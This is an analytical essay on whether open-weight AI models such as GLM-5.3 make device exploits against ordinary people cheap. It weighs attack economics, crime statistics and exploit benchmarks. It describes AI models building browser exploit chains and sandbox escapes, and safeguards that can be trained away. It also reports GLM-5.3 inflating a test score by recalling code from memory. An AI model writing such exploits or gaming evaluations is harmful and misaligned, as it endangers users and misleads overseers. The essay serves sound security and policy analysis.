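# Open-weight AI models and the cost of hacking ordinary people

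## The argument and the terms it uses

A person opens a web page in the Firefox browser, reads it and leaves. While the page loads, code inside it reads a file on the person's computer and sends a copy to whoever runs the site. This happens without the person clicking on anything, downloading anything or giving permission.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model built this attack by itself. The model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and anyone can download it. Attacks like this used to take rare skill and a lot of money, and the people capable of them mostly had little reason to target someone with nothing special on their computer. Several security researchers and commentators now argue that AI is removing the protection this gave ordinary people. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025)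 made the argument in economic terms in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They wrote that attackers could previously put great effort into one valuable target or little effort into each of millions, and that language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may let them do both at once. Dash (2026), a technology writer, concluded that any private person can now be the target of a custom-made attack.

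Whether this is right depends on several separate claims, and on some words that everyday speech uses loosely.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. For example, a programming mistake in a browser might let a web page read memory it should not have access to. The flaw does no harm by itself and may go unnoticed for decades. An *exploit* is the code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. In the opening case, the exploit is the code inside the page.

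An attacker often needs more than one exploit, because browser and phone makers expect flaws and add further barriers to contain them. One such barrier is a *sandbox*, an isolated process with very few permissions. A browser handles web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that process still cannot open the user's files. Reaching the files takes an *exploit chain*, which is several exploits used in sequence. In the Firefox experiment, one flaw gave some control over the browser's memory, and another, according to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), allowed an escape from the sandbox.

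The flaw that led out of the sandbox was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. The memory flaw was an *n-day*, meaning that its fix was already public but had not reached every device. If someone has put off a phone update for three weeks, the phone is vulnerable to every n-day that the update fixes. The *patch gap* is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users receive it. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the release that contains it comes out, and the fix is a fairly good hint about what was broken. The gap may last a few days for someone whose browser updates itself, but it never ends for someone whose phone is no longer supported by the manufacturer.

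### Open-weight models, closed models and safeguards

Training an AI model means setting a large collection of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone who has those numbers has the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two kinds of release on this basis. An *open-weight model*, such as GLM-5.3, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* can be used only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch how people use it and cut them off. Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because the model is skilled at building exploits, Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given date, so an open-weight model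 can match the April frontier but trail the October one.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter users' inputs and the model's outputs, and ban accounts. AISI explains that filters and bans work only for someone who controls access to the model, which nobody does once the weights are public. Trained refusals stay in the downloaded model, but anyone who has the weights can often train them away easily. Sometimes a model has few refusals to remove. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined GLM-5.2, the forerunner of GLM-5.3, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

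### Ordinary people and three ways of harming them

An *ordinary person* here is someone without the unusual wealth, office, access or enemies that would have justified a costly attack at pre-AI prices. A retired teacher with a savings account and an old phone qualifies, but a reporter investigating a government does not. Nor does a bank's system administrator, even one with a modest salary, because that person's password gives access to the bank's systems. If the definition used current prices, the teacher would stop counting as ordinary once attacking them became profitable, and the argument would fail by definition.

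Harm can reach the teacher through a computer in three ways that discussions of AI and hacking often run together.

*Deception* tricks a person into giving up a password or installing a malicious program. For example, a message that seems to come from the bank asks for a password (phishing), or a web page offers a false browser update. The victim's software works as its makers intended. *Device exploitation* attacks the phone or computer itself, as in the opening case, and may not require any mistake by the owner. In a *company breach*, the attacker breaks into an organisation that holds the person's data, such as a hospital, a shop or a web forum. The attacker does not touch the person's own devices, so being careful with them would not help. In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, an administrator of the forum LessWrong writes that after a breach, automated tools would probably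 search the stolen database, including private messages, for passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

The argument about cheap exploits concerns device exploitation. A language model needs no skill with vulnerabilities to write a convincing letter from a bank, so a wave of AI-written fraud would not show whether exploits have become cheap. Company breaches are a harder case because they often involve exploits and harm ordinary people. But one break-in yields the records of thousands or millions of people, so none of them has to be worth attacking individually.

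Popular versions of the argument rarely distinguish between these. Dash describes attacks tailored to a combination of software flaws and human weaknesses. Miessler (2026), in *How Easy It Would Be to Hack You*, lists getting into someone's accounts alongside leaking customer data. Real attacks do mix methods. A deceptive message may bring the victim to the page that holds the exploit. It seems best to count that as device exploitation, because the visit would have been harmless without the exploit.

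### The five premises

The argument also distinguishes two kinds of cost. The *fixed cost* is what an attacker pays once, however many people they attack. The main example is the cost of developing an exploit. The *cost per victim* is what the attacker pays again for each person, such as the cost of reaching that person and turning access into money.

1. Ordinary people have escaped exploit-based attacks chiefly because such attacks cost more than they returned.
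2. Open-weight models now exploit vulnerabilities nearly as well as the frontier, and nobody can enforce safeguards on them.
3. Working exploits for software that ordinary people use have therefore become cheap.
4. What an attacker can take from an ordinary person is worth more than the attack still costs.
5. Defences do not close the openings in time.

Conclusion: attackers will hit more ordinary people in this way, or will do more harm to those they hit.

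Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "chiefly". If price was the obstacle to using exploits, a lower price removes it. But criminals could always get into the same bank accounts by deception, and they may have left exploits alone because a fraudulent text message did the job for less. In that case, a fall in the price of exploits is enough only if it makes them competitive with the text message.

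Premise 2 combines a measurement of open-weight models' capabilities with a fact about their safeguards. The measurement goes out of date within months, so Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, expresses it as the time since closed models were at the level the best open-weight model has reached now. The fact about safeguards doesn't go out of date, because it holds for any model whose weights are public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, assert something close to both parts of the premise. They write that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic published their analysis and benefits from the contrast because it sells closed models, which is a reason to look for the same finding elsewhere but not to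 dismiss it. Their complaint about safeguards is also narrower than the premise, because it faults one developer, whereas the premise would apply to a careful developer too.

A model's distance from the frontier may matter less to a victim than whether the model can break the software on the victim's devices. A model far behind the frontier could still do this, and one level with it could still fail. A column on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model.

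Premise 3 could be false even if premise 2 is true, despite the "therefore". According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), the fixed costs of an exploit include taking a program apart to see how it works, building the exploit, and checking that it works. These costs hardly depend on how many people use the program, so attackers have concentrated on programs with very many users. If AI lowers the costs, software with few users becomes worth attacking too. But "software that ordinary people use" includes both a browser with hundreds of millions of users and a large security team, and the app for a cheap home camera, which perhaps one programmer maintains. Exploits could become cheap for the camera app and stay expensive for the browser. Carlini and colleagues expected roughly this in 2025, when they thought the models available then could not break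 the most secure systems. The 2026 version of the argument makes a bolder claim because it includes the browser.

Premise 4 is about the costs that remain once the exploit exists. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* lists finding targets, delivering the exploit to them and avoiding detection. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes a similar point about the Firefox case, saying that the exploit is one step among several and that someone still has to set up a website containing it. The attacker then has to turn a stolen file or password into money. Even if the exploit cost nothing, the attack would be unprofitable if these other steps cost more than the attacker gets from the victim.

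Carlini and colleagues limit their analysis to attackers who seek profit, but an attacker may want something other than money. A jealous former partner may highly value messages that no thief could sell, so premise 4 can hold for the former partner even where it fails for the thief.

Premise 5 depends on the words "in time", which mean that a repair must be installed on the teacher's phone before an exploit reaches it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can run the same models to find and repair flaws, and the premise is consistent with this. For example, a phone without the update is still vulnerable in June to a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in March.

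The five premises, if true, establish that attacks on ordinary people would be profitable, but not that criminals would carry them out. A criminal might make more money by using the same exploit on a company.

### The weak and the strong conclusion

"More ordinary people" can mean two things. The *weak conclusion* is that exploit-based attacks on ordinary people will be more frequent or more harmful than they would otherwise have been. The *strong conclusion* is that exploitation will become a common way for individuals to be harmed, as fraud is now, and that people will know someone it has happened to.

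For the number of attacks, the weak conclusion has a formal counterpart. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the number in a baseline case:

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{(AI)}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{(AI)}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{(baseline)}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{(baseline)}}}$$

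Here "actors" are the attackers and "attempts" are the number each attacker makes. In an invented example, ten groups without AI each try to exploit the devices of 1,000 ordinary people a year, which makes 10,000 attempts. With AI, twenty groups each make 3,000 attempts, or 60,000 in all, so the uplift is 6. The weak conclusion is true whenever the uplift, counting only exploit-based attacks on ordinary people, is above 1. But the strong conclusion would be false in this example, because in a country of 300 million people the 60,000 attempts would reach only one person in 5,000 a year even if every attempt had a different target.

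The ratio measures the number of attempts, not how much harm each one does. If attackers broke into as many phones as before but used a language model to search each one for the most damaging secret, a form of blackmail that Carlini and colleagues foresee, the uplift would be 1 even though the victims would be much worse off. The baseline is a hypothetical world without AI, not the previous year. If attacks fell from one year to the next because browsers improved, but would have fallen further without AI, the weak conclusion would still be true.

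Lambert makes a similar distinction for cybersecurity as a whole. Lambert argued that if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April 2026, the result would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". By the end of October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. By contrast, Miessler describes a future in which anyone can say "Ruin this guy" and an unrestricted model will carry it out. That is a claim about what will be possible, but the strong conclusion is true only if it also happens often.

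The strong conclusion requires more of the premises than the weak one. The weak conclusion needs premise 4 to hold only for some attackers and some victims, and premise 5 only for some devices during some weeks. For the strong conclusion, attacks on people in general must be profitable after the cost of reaching each victim, and enough devices must stay vulnerable for long enough that attackers can make a business of exploiting them. Exploits must also compete with deception, which the same criminals can use and which AI also makes cheaper.

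## Why ordinary people have seldom been worth an exploit

Most people have always been easy to hack, yet attackers have left most of them alone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley, collects figures from around 2010. One security company found that 80% of users were running outdated versions of Flash, a browser add-on for video and games. Another found that 20% of people had used a pet's name or an important date as a password. But by estimates of the time, attackers took over the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

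According to Premise 1, cost explains this gap. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, both at Microsoft Research, worked out much of the economics behind the gap long before language models could write exploits. Their work supports the premise, but less fully than one might expect.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorts attacks by how their cost grows. In a *scalable* attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much. In a *non-scalable* attack, each person takes separate effort, for example when someone researches a victim's life to guess a password. If *C(N)* is the cost of attacking *N* people, then

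$$C_{\text{scalable}}(2N) < 2\,C_{\text{scalable}}(N), \qquad C_{\text{non-scalable}}(2N) = 2\,C_{\text{non-scalable}}(N)$$

An attacker can reach far more people with spam than by working on each target individually. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each target, with that time valued at the US federal minimum wage, can attack 386 people.

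The careful attacker therefore reaches about 900,000 times fewer people and has to make up for it. An attacker's takings are the number of people attacked (*N*), times the share of attacks that succeed (*Y*), times the average value of a success (*V*). With *n* for the non-scalable attacker and *s* for the scalable one, matching the spammer requires

$$\frac{Y_n}{Y_s}\times\frac{V_n}{V_s} \;\geq\; \frac{N_s}{N_n}$$

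A better success rate isn't enough to justify the careful attacker's extra effort. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing messages fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many. Most of the extra return has to come from choosing victims who are worth far more than average, and the attacker has to be able to identify them. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Attacking the retired teacher takes time that the attacker could spend on one of them.

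Personalising the messages instead, with the same 4.5-fold improvement, would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. No human effort is that cheap, so a mass attacker has to automate everything.

Exploits can suit careless attackers as well as careful ones. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts attacks on web-page visitors through browser vulnerabilities as scalable, alongside phishing and viruses. Once the exploit exists, attacking one more visitor takes almost no extra effort. Under his theory, browser exploits should, if anything, hit everyone, so effort per target can't explain why they have seldom hit ordinary people.

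Scalable attacks are also hard to hide, which may be part of the explanation. As Herley points out, anyone who attacks millions of people alerts both defenders and competing criminals. A spammer can just write another email, but someone with a zero-day will lose the use of it, because the software's maker will fix the flaw after noticing the attack. A zero-day that might work for years against ten people may stop working within days if it is used against ten million, which is a reason to save it for valuable targets.

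### Safety in a careful crowd

Florêncio and Herley start from the observation that two billion internet users can't each have a personal attacker looking for their weakest point. Attackers go after crowds, and an attack has to pay across the whole crowd. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking *N* people is

$$U = (1-q)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,G_i \;-\; C(N)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works on a given person, *G* is what the attacker gains from that person, and *q* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud. The attacker usually can't tell in advance who is careless, so they also pay for the attacks that fail.

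In their example, a person has $100 in a bank account and uses a dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each criminal's expected gain per person attacked falls from $100 to a millionth of a dollar. The dog owner is safe because most other people chose different passwords, which makes the attack unprofitable.

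This argument applies only partly to exploits. The dog's-name attack fails on nearly everyone, whereas an exploit for a popular browser works on anyone with a vulnerable version, which can be a large share of users. Careful users therefore protect careless ones much less. So the argument explains why people get away with bad passwords better than it explains why they get away with out-of-date browsers. For browsers, the cost of the exploit and the small return from each victim must explain more.

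### Wide or deep, but not both

Carlini and colleagues put those two quantities into a simple model:

$$\text{value} = \text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims} - \text{cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit}$$

The profit per victim is what remains after the cost per victim, and the last term is the fixed cost.

They use the model to explain why attackers neglected software with few users. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for an application with 10 million, but it doesn't cost 1,000 times less. Suppose each victim yields $1, the exploit for the popular application costs $1 million, and the exploit for the obscure one costs $50,000. Attacking every user of the popular application would make $9 million, while attacking every user of the obscure one would lose $40,000. The obscure application would be worth attacking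 only if its exploit cost less than $10,000.

Cost also explains why mass attacks have been so generic. An attacker who needs millions of victims can't study each one, so they all get the same attack. Ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for unlocking them, suits this approach well because nearly everyone wants their files back. Reading one victim's messages to find a better threat might bring in more money, but if that takes someone an hour, the labor will usually cost more than it adds.

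At the other extreme, a single bank may be worth enough to an attacker to justify an expensive exploit and months of work. Spending both on a person with $5,000 in savings has not been profitable.

A slightly different version of premise 1 is that skilled attackers are scarce. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity". Few people can carry out a sophisticated attack, and those who can have better things to do than attack a software company with 50 employees. Irregular writes about organisations, but the point applies even more strongly to the teacher. So an attack on the teacher could be profitable and still not happen, because the expert would earn more by spending the time elsewhere. A model that does the expert's work would remove this limit as well as lower the cost.

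### What exploits cost and whom they have hit

The best public evidence on fixed costs comes from brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and sell them on, mostly to governments. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no action by the phone's owner, and up to $5 million for the Android equivalent. SecurityWeek reported that another broker, Operation Zero, offered $20 million when Crowdfense's published maximum was $3 million. These are the highest prices brokers advertise, not records of sales, and a typical seller may get much less.

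Browser exploits are cheaper. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) values a complete exploit chain for Chrome at $250,000 in its headline. Software makers also pay for reports of flaws so that they can fix them, but Google's largest such payment as of 2022 was a fraction of what a broker advertises. ForkLog puts it at $605,000, for five flaws that could be used together to break into an Android phone.

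Herley's 2016 paper cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, the buyer of a $250,000 Chrome chain would have to infect 1.4 to 2.5 million computers to break even, and the buyer of a $7 million phone exploit would have to infect 39 to 70 million phones. These estimates are rough, since the prices come from different years and a ransom can bring in far more than reselling access. But a campaign of that size would very likely alert the software's maker before the attacker had recovered the price of the exploit.

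The broker's price matters even to someone who found the flaw cheaply. A researcher who spends $20,000 building an iPhone exploit and could sell it for $7 million gives up most of that sum by using it on the public. For AI to change this, it has to lower the market price as well as the cost of development. It is unsettled whether it will. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) called the future of this market one of the most hotly debated topics in the field. Criminals also have their own suppliers. In *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, Antipov (2026) reports on a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of the underground trade in zero-days.

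The known victims of expensive phone exploits are mostly people a government wanted to watch. Researchers at Citizen Lab and Amnesty International have found Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the phones of journalists, human rights activists and opposition politicians. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that several commercial spyware vendors and suspected state-backed groups had used since at least November 2025, in separate campaigns in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Apple fixed another flaw that attackers had already used.

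Premise 1 predicts this pattern, but the pattern also partly reflects where researchers look. An activist who suspects surveillance may send a phone to a laboratory, while the teacher almost certainly won't, so researchers would be less likely to document an attack on the teacher.

### How individuals lose money online

Crime statistics cover a much broader group of people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) collects complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The table below shows only selected categories, so its rows don't add up to the total.

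| Category in 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Fraud using the internet or other technology | 452,868 | $17.7 billion |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.3 billion |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32.3 million |
| Malware | 893 | $19.4 million |
| Botnet | 715 | $13.9 million |

Fraud made up about 85% of the losses. Ransomware, malware (malicious software in general) and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) together made up about 0.3%. Even that share includes a lot of deception, because criminals trick many victims into installing malware.

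The 0.3% should not be taken literally. The figures include businesses, and the FBI warns that its ransomware losses are artificially low because they usually leave out lost business and some victims report no amount. The FBI also sorts complaints by type of crime, not by how the criminal got in. If someone used an exploit to steal the teacher's bank password, the complaint might well be filed under personal data breach. But even if exploits had caused all the losses in that category, which is very unlikely, device compromise would still account for only about 7%.

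Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a sample of people in England and Wales about crimes against them, including those they never reported. For the year to June 2026, it estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud and 817,000 of computer misuse. Of the computer misuse incidents, 689,000 involved unauthorised access to personal information, and the remaining 128,000 or so were mostly computer viruses.

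Most unauthorised access seems to come through company databases and online accounts rather than device exploitation. In a more detailed survey for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that offenders got information from a company's customer database in 28% of cases, through a social media or messaging account in 26%, and through an email account in 16%. Only 10% of virus incidents cost the victim money.

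In 79% of fraud incidents in the British survey, the offender and the victim had no contact, so the fraud figure isn't a count of successful deceptions. Most were thefts from bank or card accounts, and a stolen card number could have come from a hacked shop, a fake website or an infected computer. The American figures are better evidence that deception matters, because their largest categories are investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, at $3.0 billion, in which criminals trick organisations into sending payments. Both countries' statistics also miss people who never noticed that anyone had broken into their phone.

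### Deception may simply pay better

The fraud figures raise a problem for premise 1, because criminals have found ordinary people worth a great deal of effort. The FBI puts losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud alone at $7.2 billion, and describes organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked workers to run the scams. These workers befriend a victim by text message, show the victim fake profits and encourage larger and larger payments. *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune, describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer. Criminals could have afforded an exploit at pre-AI prices for a victim like that, if they had known about him in advance and had needed an exploit to get the money.

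Criminals may have seldom used exploits against ordinary people because fraudulent messages paid better. Florêncio and Herley observe that a profitable attack may never appear if another attack on the same kind of asset pays better. For example, researchers found a clever way to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN. But European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection, so thieves had little reason to use the researchers' method.

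Deception has two advantages that would remain even if exploits were cheaper. One is that the victims identify themselves. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that an absurd opening email helps the scammer because only the most promising victims reply. The scammer can then spend hours on those people and no time on the rest. An exploit lets the attacker into thousands of phones without showing which owners have money worth stealing.

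The other advantage of deception is that the victim hands over the money. An exploit provides only access, and Herley stressed in a 2016 paper that turning access into money is often the hard part, since banks can reverse transfers.

The more criminals can earn by deception, the cheaper exploits must become before they would switch to them. For example, a hypothetical gang might have the staff for only one campaign. A text-message scam would earn it $300,000, while an exploit campaign would bring in $500,000 before the cost of the exploit. If the exploit cost $1 million, the gang would lose money by using it. At $250,000, the exploit campaign would make a profit of $250,000, which is still less than the scam would earn. The gang would choose the exploit only if it cost less than $200,000.

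I would expect deception to raise the bar in this way without blocking exploits altogether.

Criminals have different skills, which is how Florêncio and Herley explain why several kinds of attack on the same accounts coexist. A gang without fluent writers might start using exploits as soon as exploits became profitable. Exploits also reach people who never answer a strange message, and they don't need a building full of workers.

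### Exploit kits and router botnets

From the late 2000s until about 2016, criminals used exploits on ordinary people in large numbers, even though phishing and spam were available. They did this with *exploit kits*, ready-made packages that checked the software of anyone who visited a web page and tried exploits that matched it. Criminals brought in visitors through hacked websites and malicious advertisements, and used the kits to install ransomware or programs that stole bank passwords.

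A kit's developer collected the exploits once and rented the kit to many gangs, which spread the fixed costs among them. Blackhole, the leading kit of the early 2010s, cost about $1,500 a year. The exploits were mostly n-days, which cost far less than zero-days and lost little value when defenders noticed them. They worked because so many people were behind on updates, as the 80% figure for Flash shows.

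Arrests interrupted this business, but it shrank for good because browsers became harder to attack. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in 2013, and other kits soon took over its customers. Angler, the most successful of them, disappeared in 2016 after further arrests in Russia, and this time no kit of similar importance replaced it. By then browsers were updating themselves, which shortened the useful life of each n-day. They were also blocking Flash and Java, the add-ons that kits had relied on most, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Better sandboxes meant that one exploit was often no longer enough. Many criminals went back to malicious email attachments and other forms of deception.

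British survey data fit this history. The BBC's *Nearly six million fraud and cyber crimes last year, ONS says* reported 1.4 million virus infections in the first official estimate, for 2015–16. The year to June 2026 had roughly 128,000 remaining incidents. The early estimate used a shorter run of interviews, but the fall is far too large to be only a change in method. It still doesn't measure the decline of exploit kits, because many of the viruses came by email.

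Exploit kits are evidence that criminals do not always prefer deception to exploits. Criminals used both when exploits were cheap and many devices were out of date, then relied more on deception when exploitation became harder, as they would if cost mattered. The history also suggests that for mass use, the price of exploits has to be closer to a rental fee of $1,500 a year than to a broker's price of $7 million.

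Home routers and cameras never got most of the protections that ended the success of exploit kits. Many don't update themselves, and their owners rarely think about them. In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of these devices, at first by trying factory-set passwords, which requires no exploit. Later versions added exploits, and in November 2016 one version's attempts to exploit a flaw in home routers disrupted internet service for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

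Router botnets can be profitable even when the routers' owners have nothing worth stealing, because the attacker wants their internet connections. Mirai's operators used their botnet to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Florêncio and Herley allow for cases like this, in which an attacker profits from a machine while its owner loses little or nothing. An attacker could therefore have had reason to use a cheap exploit on the teacher's router long before the teacher's savings were worth the effort.

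## How closely open-weight models match the frontier at exploitation

A specialist used to collect exploits in a kit and rent it to many gangs. According to premise 2, anyone can now download a model that does much of the specialist's work nearly as well as the best closed models.

Exploitation involves three skills: finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, and carrying out a long intrusion, in which the attacker moves from machine to machine inside a network. A model can match the frontier in one and trail in another. The retired teacher has most to fear from a model that can write working exploits, because someone with an exploit for the teacher's phone can read its messages without crossing a company network. Tests of long intrusions are more relevant to the hospitals and shops that hold the teacher's data.

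Most of the evidence concerns four open-weight models from 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, releasing the latter's weights about two weeks later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Evaluators usually compare these models with Anthropic's closed models: Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April) and Mythos 5 (June).

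### Finding flaws

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at this. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives its score on CyberGym, a test built from real vulnerabilities, as 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.)

CyberGym is a poor guide to how well models find unknown flaws, though. The model is given the program's code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. When models look for new flaws, most of what they find is worthless. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which manual review of 759 crashes confirmed nine zero-days.

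Z.ai's field trial is better evidence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. It rated 1,097 medium severity or worse, and some were about 40 years old. But researchers from two universities and several Chinese security firms took part, so the count doesn't show how much the model could have done alone. Anthropic says defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000, but they had more time and looked at different software.

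Memory can also inflate scores on such tests. Irregular, an evaluation company, planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This wouldn't work for a real undiscovered flaw, because the original contains it too. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so memory probably distorts the scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

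### Building a working exploit

To exploit a flaw, an attacker first turns it into a limited power, such as the ability to change one part of the program's memory, and then combines several such powers into full control. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), all of Anthropic, wrote that their biggest worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to do both.

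ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far along this path a model gets. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test as using 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 marks per vulnerability. The lowest are for reaching the faulty code and crashing it, and the highest is for *arbitrary code execution*, running any code the attacker chooses. The model's score is the share of all available marks it earns.

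GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on exploits in July, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, but its general ability evidently had not carried over to exploits.

Even these low scores overstate how useful a model is to an attacker, because they give credit for partial exploits, which an attacker can do little with. In a joint test that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2, but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable US models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that GLM-5.2 had also produced no full exploit. So as late as July, premise 2 was plainly false on this test.

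The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weakness might be explained by distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. This is a guess, but it would make some sense if the closed models Kimi K3 was trained on had refused to write exploits.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

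Anthropic then ran ExploitBench itself and counted only complete exploits. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within what chance would produce. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, which is also too small a difference to mean much. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test, and the step from zero to a few successes is more informative than the gap between 4% and 6%.

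Both models failed about seven times out of eight on ExploitBench. For an attacker this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it is usually easy to check whether an exploit works, and the attacker can throw away the failures. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 12% and ten attempts, this comes to 72%. The real figure is probably lower, since attempts on the same vulnerability aren't independent and the model may fail every time on some vulnerabilities. The 410 attempts work out to ten for each of the 41 vulnerabilities, so all 50 successes could in principle have come from five of them.

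A success on ExploitBench is also not yet an attack on a Chrome user, because the test covers only V8, and an attacker who controls V8 in the browser is still inside the sandbox. Anthropic went further in a less formal trial, in which one researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from the visitor's computer. This was a single session supervised by an expert, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail at the same task.

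How far to trust these results depends partly on who produced them. Anthropic and Z.ai compete, so their agreement that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos might seem reassuring. But both gain from the claim. It supports Anthropic's case for keeping such models closed, and it makes Z.ai look like an equal of the American companies. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for approaching US models. (They fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.)

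Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Mythos Preview and mentions sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated its cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of tests. If they are right, GLM-5.3 may still match Mythos Preview, but that would be less alarming.

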